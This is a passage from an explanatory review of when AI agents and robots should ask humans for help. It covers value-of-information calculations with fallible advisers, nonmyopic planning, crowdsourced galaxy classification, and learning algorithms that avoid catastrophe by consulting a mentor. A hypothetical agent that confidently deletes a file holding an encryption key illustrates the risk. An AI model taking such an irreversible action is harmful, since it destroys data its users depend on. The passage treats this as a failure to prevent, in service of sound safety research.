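The last plan is best because the first adviser approves 86.5% of commands, and after an approval the second answer can't change anything. After a rejection, the second answer is worth about 4.04. A myopic agent would give up 0.2 for it at that point, but it never gets there because it sees no reason to ask the first adviser.

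### Why asking the same person twice doesn't help

The gain depends on the second answer being new evidence. If the first adviser rejected a command because they misunderstood it, they will probably reject it again for the same reason. The second rejection then adds no information, and the agent's confidence stays at 70%. An agent that counted the two rejections as independent would stop and lose an average of 0.15 per command before query costs.

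Asking a different person can have the same problem to a lesser degree, for example if both advisers learned from the same faulty documentation. Suppose the second adviser repeats the first one's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently. The two answers together are then worth about 0.20 instead of 0.545, which is less than the expected query cost of 0.227. If the second adviser repeats the first one's answer about 78% of the time, the two answers are worth nothing. Asking the same person again can help if the first answer was a slip, such as a click on the wrong button, because the person is unlikely to make the same slip twice.

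### Increasing returns

People usually expect diminishing returns from advice, with the first opinion worth most and each later one worth less. Here the first is worth nothing and the second is worth a lot. The pattern continues unevenly if the agent can ask more independent advisers with the same rates:

| Advisers asked | Value of all their answers | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
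| 2 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.784 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.861 | 0.077 |

The value of perfect information is 1, so the gains from adding advisers must eventually level off, but the fourth adviser adds more than the third. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds similar repeated increases in marginal value in a more general model, at the points where further information changes the action.

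Economists call this a non-concavity. A value curve is concave if each extra unit of information adds no more value than the one before. As *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains, Radner and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that the first small amount of information often adds no value. When it doesn't, any information that is useful in larger amounts must have increasing returns somewhere, since free information can't have negative value. This happens because, as in the example, a small amount of information won't change the decision of an agent that isn't close to its break-even confidence.

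The result depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move the agent's beliefs. Under this measure, if the agent gets the most useful kind of evidence for each amount, the value is concave and even a tiny amount of information is worth something. With the least useful kind, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

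For example, an adviser who catches only 5% of harmful commands but never rejects a harmless one removes, on average, about 0.01 bits of uncertainty per answer, compared with about 0.09 bits for an adviser with rates of 0.80 and 0.90. Yet the first adviser's answer is worth 0.05, because a rejection, though rare, is conclusive, while a single answer from the second is worth nothing. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore look for someone whose rejections are conclusive, even if that person seldom rejects a command.

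### Looking further ahead

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, describe the same problem in medical diagnosis. A program that values tests one at a time can reject every test even when a pair of them would be worth doing. They also point out that the usual myopic procedure is inconsistent, because it values each test as if the doctor will act right afterwards, then repeats the calculation and may recommend another test.

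Their partial remedy works like this:

1. Calculate the value of each test by itself, minus its cost. If any result is positive, do the best test.
2. Otherwise, rank the tests by that result, and calculate the net value of doing the first two, the first three and so on.
3. If any of these groups has a positive net value, do the first test, then start again with its result.

In the example with two advisers, asking either one alone has a net value of −0.2, but asking both has a net value of 0.145. The agent therefore asks the first adviser. If they approve, it runs the command, and if they reject, it asks the second. This is the best plan in the table, although the method calculated only the value of asking both.

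To value large groups of tests quickly, Heckerman and colleagues add up "weights of evidence". The weight of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under one possibility divided by its probability under the other. A rejection weighs ln(0.80/0.10), or about 2.08 in favor of harm, and an approval weighs about −1.50. The agent should stop when the total exceeds 2.25. One rejection falls just short of this threshold, and two exceed it. When there are many independent tests, the total roughly follows a normal curve, so a program can estimate, without listing every combination of results, how likely the total is to cross the threshold.

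The method handles only decisions with two actions and two states, and it doesn't consider every order of tests. Looking ahead isn't always necessary. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which a myopic analysis, which doesn't look ahead, did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

An exact calculation can be extremely hard. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2009) consider observations that are independent once the truth is known, as the advisers' answers are. They prove that computing the value of a set of such observations is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a complicated logic puzzle. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can guarantee even an approximation within a fixed factor.

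This hardness appears when the advisers have different rates. Twenty such advisers can give more than a million patterns of answers. When the rates are all the same, only the number of rejections matters, so the table of one to five advisers takes a few lines of arithmetic. Choosing the best group to ask is harder still in some more general models.

Krause and Guestrin did find fast exact methods for chains, in which each unknown is directly related only to its neighbors, like temperatures at successive hours. They tested one on finding the edges of certain DNA regions, where the computer could ask an expert whether particular positions lay inside a region. With six questions, the exact method's classification error was 25% lower than that of a greedy method, which picks one question at a time. On temperature data, the exact method was only a few percent better when it could take up to about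 half of the possible readings.

Their earlier paper, *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2005), guarantees near-optimal choices when the goal is to reduce uncertainty. But reducing uncertainty doesn't always improve the decision, as the opening example shows.

### Second opinions about galaxies

Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies, provided a test with real answers. Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, trained a model that predicted a galaxy's classification with 88% accuracy before anyone had voted and 98% after many votes. The system had to decide, vote by vote, whether to ask another volunteer or give its answer.

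A system that considered only the next vote did exactly as well as one that never asked, because no single volunteer's vote was informative enough to change its initial prediction. Similarly, no single adviser could change the agent's action. But a galaxy had 44 votes on average, and together they could change the prediction.

Kamar and Horvitz's method samples whole sequences of future votes instead of searching every branch. At the end of each sequence, when the evidence is strongest, it draws a likely true answer and checks how well the system would have done by stopping at each earlier point. Averaging these results over many sequences shows whether another vote is worth requesting.

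When a correct answer earned a dollar and a vote cost a hundredth of a cent, the method matched the accuracy of collecting every vote while using 54% of the volunteers. A search of every branch up to 16 votes ahead took longer and still stopped collecting votes too early on many galaxies.

In this test, a classification was "correct" if at least 80% of volunteers agreed on it, and galaxies that never reached that level of agreement counted as undecidable. The experiment therefore shows that the method could predict the crowd's verdict from fewer votes. It can't show how often the crowd was right, because a mistake shared by most volunteers would count as correct.

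### Robots that plan whom they will meet

A robot that can ask only the people it passes must plan for help before it needs any. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, study a robot that travels through an office building and may lose track of its location. People in the offices can tell it where it is, but only when it is at their door.

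They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP describes an agent that acts step by step without being able to see the true state of the world, such as which corridor it is in. The model specifies the following:

- how likely each action is to lead to each new state
- what the agent might observe along the way
- how much reward it gets.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The best plan is non-myopic because it maximizes expected total reward over all steps.

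Rosenthal and colleagues add three numbers for each person:

- Availability is the chance that the person answers at all.
- Accuracy is the chance that an answer is right, if they give one.
- The cost of asking reduces the robot's reward only if the person answers.

By these definitions, the scripted person in Pathak and Krishna's benchmark has an availability of 85% and an accuracy of about 94%. The model penalizes the robot only for questions that get answered, so there is no penalty for knocking on the door of somebody who probably won't respond. That seems reasonable if the office is empty, but less so if the person hears the robot and ignores it. The model also assumes that asking the same person again won't produce a different answer, so a robot that gets no reply has to do something else.

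### When the less available helper is the better choice

Rosenthal and colleagues' test problem has a starting point, two offices and two final destinations. A robot heads for one of the offices and gets there 75% of the time. Otherwise it ends up in the other office without knowing it. It then chooses between two moves, and the right one depends on which office it is in. The right move earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10.

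Without help, the robot should assume it reached the office it was aiming for. That is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, whichever office it chose.

Now suppose the person in office A answers 70% of the time, the person in office B answers 40% of the time, and both are always right. An answer costs 1, and the robot can ask once. It might seem obvious that the robot should head for office A, where it is more likely to get an answer. In fact, office B is better:

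| | Head for office A | Head for office B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is where it intended, and gets an answer | 52.5% | 30% |
| Robot is in the other office, and gets an answer | 10% | 17.5% |
| Robot gets no answer | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chance that it is where it intended, given no answer | 60% | 86% |
| Expected value | 6.4 | 8.0 |

The answer changes the robot's move only when the robot is in the wrong office. It then turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 10, so it is worth 20. If the robot heads for office B and misses, it ends up at the door of the more available person, who tells it about the mistake 70% of the time. If it heads for office A and misses, it hears about the mistake only 40% of the time. The chance that the robot misses and is told is 0.175 on the way to B and 0.10 on the way to A. Before query costs, asking is therefore worth 0.175 × 20 = 3.5 on the way to B and 0.10 × 20 = 2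 on the way to A.

Silence is also evidence about where the robot is. A robot that headed for B and gets no answer becomes more confident that it is in B, because the person in A would probably have replied. If it had headed for A, the same silence would make it less confident that it is in A. If the person in A always answered and the person in B never did, silence would be as informative as an answer. The robot should still head for B, because it incurs no penalty when nobody answers.

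For a robot that has chosen office B, making the person in B more available lowers the expected value. If they answered 70% of the time instead of 40%, it would fall from 8.0 to 7.8. Their extra answers would only confirm what the robot was going to do anyway, and each would reduce the value by 1.

Heading for office B is still better if the people are sometimes wrong. If both people are right 90% of the time and otherwise name the other office, heading for B is worth about 7.1 and heading for A about 5.1. A robot that planned its first move without considering later questions would value both routes at 5 and might pick either.

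Rosenthal and colleagues also modeled a 37-office part of their own building, using a study of when people in 78 offices were available. The best plan took the robot on a longer route past people who were more often available. They conclude that this route makes the robot more likely to find help and finish its task, but they report no success rates for the two routes, and the result comes from a model, not from trips by a real robot.

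### Learning who answers

These plans depend on each person's availability and accuracy, which may be unknown when the robot starts work. A lost robot can't measure accuracy directly, because it has no correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Rosenthal and colleagues' robot instead uses its own belief about where it is. If it is 75% sure that it is at office A and 25% sure that it is at office B, and nobody answers, it attributes three-quarters of the non-response to the person in A and a quarter to the person in B. It divides credit for answers the same way. It estimates each person's accuracy by checking how well their answers match its belief about its location. It sometimes follows its current plan and sometimes acts at random to learn more. It recalculates the plan only when a statistical test shows that its estimates have changed significantly.

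In the test problem, the robot's estimates reached 67% and 41%, close to the true 70% and 40%. It recalculated its plan about 20 to 30 times while learning availability, and about 30 to 40 times when it was also learning accuracy. Earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million recalculations on problems of similar size. But the robot took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to learn about two people, and people in a building could change their habits or jobs in that time.

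The authors acknowledge that the estimates may never become exactly right. Suppose one person always answers and another never does. When no one answers, the robot can't be sure whose door it is at, so it partly attributes the silence to the person who always answers. This makes that person seem less helpful than they are and could lead the robot to avoid them.

Exploring was also expensive. Over 10,000 runs, the average rewards were:

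| Robot | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Only explores | −0.2 |
| Explores and follows its plan | 3.0 |
| Only follows its plan | 4.7 |
| Knows the true rates from the start | 5.6 |

The paper nevertheless prefers the second robot, because the third earned very little when it happened to choose the path with lower availability first. That may be a good reason to accept a lower average, but the averages don't support the paper's claim that its method consistently earns more than the alternatives.

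The starting assumptions also matter. The robots initially assumed that nobody would ever answer, so their first plan never included asking. A robot that only follows such a plan has little chance to discover that the assumption is wrong. When silence carries no penalty and an answer carries a penalty of 1, a few early questions are worth asking to find someone who could help on every later trip. A myopic calculation leaves out this benefit.

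The model also gives each person one fixed rate of availability, but Nanavati and colleagues found that the same person's willingness to help depended heavily on how busy they were. Rosenthal and Veloso, in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, consider another option for a robot that finds nobody where it needs help, such as at an elevator whose buttons it can't press. The robot can go to an office and bring somebody back, so it has to decide how long to wait for someone to come by before it interrupts a person in an office.

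### Models with a perfect helper

Earlier models often assumed a helper without these limitations. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) give the agent an "oracle", a person or a very accurate sensor that reveals the agent's exact state, wherever it is, for a fixed penalty. The agent gets no other observations, so at each step it either acts or consults the oracle.

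If the robot in the two-office problem could consult an oracle for a penalty of 1, it could always find out where it was and would get a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 by either route, so neither the choice of route nor the information in silence would matter. Assuming such an oracle makes planning much easier, but it removes the reasons for planning whom to meet. The robot must still decide when to ask. *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (2008) adds look-ahead to an earlier rule that simply weighed consulting the oracle against acting.

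Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, assume a different kind of perfect helper. Their agent may be unsure what state it is in, how its actions work, and which outcomes the person wants. It asks an expert, "I think this is the best action. Should I do it?" If the expert says no, it proposes its next choice. Doshi and colleagues argue that people often know what they want a machine to do even when they couldn't describe its state in terms it could use.

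The agent keeps a collection of possible models of the world. For each action, it calculates how much worse that action would be than the best one under each model, then averages these losses, weighting each model by its probability. The agent asks if even the smallest average loss is greater than the query cost.

This smallest expected loss is the value of perfect information, which is 5 in the opening example. The rule is therefore the usual calculation for an adviser who is always right. Doshi and colleagues assume the expert knows the correct model, has seen everything the agent has seen, and will answer.

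The rule can go wrong when advisers are fallible. In the second-opinion example, the smallest expected loss is 1 and the query cost is 0.2, so the agent would ask. But if it then trusted a single rejection and stopped, it would do 0.35 worse on average, including the query cost, than if it had never asked. Doshi and colleagues allow for some disagreement between the expert's answers and a correct model when the agent updates its beliefs, mainly because their solutions are approximate. They make no such allowance when the agent decides whether to ask.

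They tested the rule on four standard problems, with a program playing the expert. The table gives the average shortfall from the reward of an agent that knew the correct model, so lower is better:

| Problem | No learning | Learning without questions | Learning with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 46.5 | 50.7 | 33.3 |
| Shuttle | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Gridworld | 33.1 | 102 | 21.4 |
| Hallway | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

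Asking questions helped in every problem, while learning without them never helped and sometimes made things worse. In the Hallway problem, though, the agent was still asking at nearly every step after 50 attempts. It learned successfully only after the researchers told it which places it could reach from each position. A program can answer that many questions without getting tired, but an agent that asks a person would need this information from the start.

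## Learners that ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar

A basic objection to the value-of-information rule is that an agent can't estimate what a warning is worth if it hasn't conceived of the danger. The rule starts from a list of what might happen. The agent in effect gives any danger missing from the list a probability of zero, so it sees no value in a warning about it. Suppose an agent is clearing out old files and comes to one that holds an encryption key. It has considered that a program might still need the file, but not that the company can't read its backups without the key. It is 99.9% sure that the deletion is harmless, so it values a person's answer at zero and deletes the file.

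The main alternative is for the agent to ask whenever a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. It then only needs to recognize that it has no experience of anything similar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when this can keep an agent safe without making it ask forever.

### Why small risks matter so much

In this model, the agent faces a long series of rounds. In each, it sees a situation and either picks an action or asks a mentor to pick one. A round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. "Catastrophe" means any harm that nobody can repair. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's choices.

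The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through every round. With a 1% risk per round, the chance of getting through 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or 37%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 is about 0.004%. The risk per round has to be about 0.001% for a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

Most learning theory looks at average performance, which can hide a high overall risk of catastrophe. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and is otherwise safe. Its average payoff is 99.95%, but its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is only 0.6%. Plaut and colleagues therefore look at total regret, which here means the mentor's chance of getting through every round minus the agent's. They want it to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

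### Why an agent may have to keep asking

In general, an agent cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe unless it keeps asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls towards zero, there are environments where the mentor it asks is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In the proof, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. With the steepest risks the construction allows, a wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average. But the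 agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be well above the number of questions and well below the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would get through at least 60% of the time.

### How an agent can ask less and less

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough. Its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks can then both approach zero, under three assumptions:

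- The agent knows a class of policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) that includes the mentor's. The class must be learnable in standard online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. Technically, it needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are sufficiently spread out. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions the class can produce.
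- Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed number L. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. Without it, a single mistake could be fatal however similar the situations were, and they prove that safety is again impossible in general.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

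The algorithm works like this:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. At random times it asks the mentor, then lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and works out what that policy would do.
3. It looks for the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the action.

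The test in step 3 depends on the planned action as well as the situation. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and L is 0.2, and the mentor has chosen "delete" at 0.40 and "keep" at 0.52. If the agent plans to delete at 0.43, it goes ahead, because the nearest deletion is 0.03 away and the added risk is at most 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.6%. If it plans to delete at 0.50, it asks, because the nearest deletion is 0.10 away. The situation at 0.52 is closer but doesn't count, since the mentor kept the file there.

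The guarantee holds because step 1 limits the number of mistakes and step 3 limits the risk from each one. If the threshold shrinks at the right rate as the number of rounds grows, the total added risk approaches zero.

A simpler method for situations on a line has bounds that are easy to calculate. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each and reuses the answer there. After it has used an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and asks again where it has no answer. It can make a mistake only in an interval that contains a point where the mentor switches actions. If there is just one such point, L is 1 and the line has length 1, one choice of settings guarantees the following:

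| Rounds | Share of rounds with a question, at most | Added chance of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 100,000,000 | 5% | 0.04% |

In the impossible case, by contrast, the mentor can switch actions at thousands of points, and that number grows with the number of rounds.

### High reward as well as safety

An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect the next situation, sometimes permanently. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent needs help because, without further information, it can only guess which is which.

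They prove that, under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of rounds in which it asks a question goes to zero. The agent and the mentor run separately from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell gets no credit for doing as well as anyone could there.

The proof multiplies a bound on total added risk by roughly the number of rounds to get a bound on lost reward. For example, if the added risk is at most 0.4% over a million rounds and each round's reward is at most 1, the agent loses at most about 4,000 in total, or 0.004 per round. The paper also shows that the distance test works with any learning algorithm that performs well enough when mistakes are recoverable, whereas the 2024 proof covers one particular algorithm.

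Plaut and colleagues say their method isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. It also needs many questions when situations have many features. With ten features and a million rounds, its formula gives a question in about 53% of rounds, ignoring constant factors, and the 2024 algorithm's formula gives about 72%.

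A mentor may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only act or do nothing. It never acts when a situation is too far from what it knows. In more familiar situations, it acts until the evidence shows that acting does harm, so it can learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. If every situation is far from what it knows, no algorithm can guarantee good results, because the agent can't learn without risking disaster.

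### A mentor who makes mistakes

Both papers with a mentor define success as doing nearly as well as the mentor, so the agent can inherit the mentor's errors. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round would get through 10,000 rounds without one only 37% of the time, and so would an agent that copied them perfectly. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application that lacks one. People who approve most of the dangerous commands they review, as Anthropic's testers did, wouldn't qualify.

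Under other assumptions, an agent can avoid inheriting its mentor's errors. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Kosoy that can let an agent outperform its mentor. The method assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one, and that the number of possible worlds is finite.

The theory covers a mentor who makes the same mistake every time, because that mentor still follows a fixed policy. It doesn't cover random mistakes, because both proofs assume that one fixed policy in the known class matches all of the mentor's answers.

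Copying makes a slip worse because the agent can reuse the wrong answer, about 30 times before it splits the interval in the million-round row of the table above. The distance test doesn't protect against slips, because it limits the harm from applying a correct answer to a slightly different situation, and a slip can be disastrous even in the situation the agent asked about. Even without copying, the guarantee allows up to about 158,000 questions. If one answer in a million is a slip that causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one such slip across that many questions is about 15%.

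Standard online learning can handle some noise, but the usual bound on extra mistakes is then roughly the square root of the number of rounds, which is too weak for the 2025 paper's result, according to that paper. Over a million rounds, the bound would allow about 1,000 mistakes, so with L equal to 1, the distance threshold would have to be well below 0.001 to keep the total risk small. With two features, covering every situation at a spacing of 0.001 takes about a million questions, or one per round.

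Two other papers address parts of the noise problem. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) allows for occasional misjudgments of feedback if they average out, but a systematic error can add a loss in every round. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that some loss is unavoidable when feedback can fail to show which action is better. In its example, the feedback on two actions is a coin toss regardless of which is better, so the learner picks the worse one half the time.

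In simulations for *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), a mistaken expert at worst gave the learner no help, while an adversarial one could lead it to a false belief about which world it was in. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the learner pays for experts' answers, which it need not follow, and learns how to correct them. The guarantee includes the losses it makes while learning. These results concern losses that accumulate over many rounds, and limiting those losses is weaker protection than keeping the total chance of an irreparable error near zero.

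### The two approaches on one example

The two approaches differ in the example of the agent clearing out files. Suppose the agent is confident about deletions in general and the mentor has approved many of them.

| What the agent is about to do | Value calculation | Distance test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the encryption key | Wrongly goes ahead | Asks, if the distance measure reflects what the file contains |
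| Delete a harmless file in a new format | Goes ahead | Asks unnecessarily |
| Run a familiar type of command that is harmful 5% of the time | Asks | Wrongly goes ahead |

In the last row, local generalization fails because the harmful commands differ from the others in a way the distance measure does not capture. The agent has seen the mentor approve many commands that look the same, but with the opening example's payoffs and adviser, an answer is still worth 3.525. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor guide to risks the agent already knows about.

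The value calculation requires probabilities, payoffs, the query cost, and the person's catch rate and pass rate. The agent asks too little if it leaves out a danger or is overconfident, and too much if it overrates the person. The distance test requires a good distance measure, a threshold, and a class of policies that includes the mentor's. An agent using this test doesn't need to know how likely or how bad a harm would be, but it would also ask a tired reviewer whose answer is worth nothing, and then follow that answer.

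### Building unfamiliarity into the prior

An agent can combine the two approaches by reserving some probability for harm it hasn't thought of. One simple way is Laplace's rule of succession. If the agent knows of k similar commands, all harmless, it gives the next one a 1 in k + 2 chance of being harmful. With a gain of 10 from a harmless command and the original adviser, the best choices before subtracting a query cost are:

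| Loss from a harmful command | Drop the command | Ask | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0–1 similar commands | 2–158 | 159 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–20 similar commands | 21–1,598 | 1,599 or more |

The agent now asks about fairly unfamiliar commands without having to imagine what could go wrong. But it drops the most unfamiliar ones, because approval from an adviser who misses 20% of harmful commands isn't reassuring enough. If the adviser caught 99% of harmful commands and the loss were 100, the agent would ask even about a command unlike any it knew. It still has to decide which commands count as similar, so this approach needs something like a distance measure too. Someone also has to choose how large a loss to assume for harms nobody has imagined.

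In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) develop this idea for an idealized learner. The real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a huge loss that it has never experienced. Whenever something happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that it will incur this loss from then on. This lowers the value it expects from continuing, and if that value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

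Suppose the imagined loss is 99 per round and has probability P. The agent's expected value is then at most 1 − 100P, so the mentor takes over if P is 2% or more. With an imagined loss of 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough. The agent hands over control based on the expected value of continuing, without calculating what the mentor's help is worth.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest computer program that can pick out the present moment from the agent's history. "The first time a backup disappears" needs only a short program, so it counts as very novel. They prove that if the imagined loss is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause an event that a short program can recognize, and only a mentor can. They also prove that handovers to the mentor become rare as the agent gains experience.

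However, the guarantee protects against a harmful event only if the mentors never cause it. The agent may also avoid beneficial new actions, because its prior doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, so practical use would require an approximation, which Ebtekar and Cohen leave to future work.
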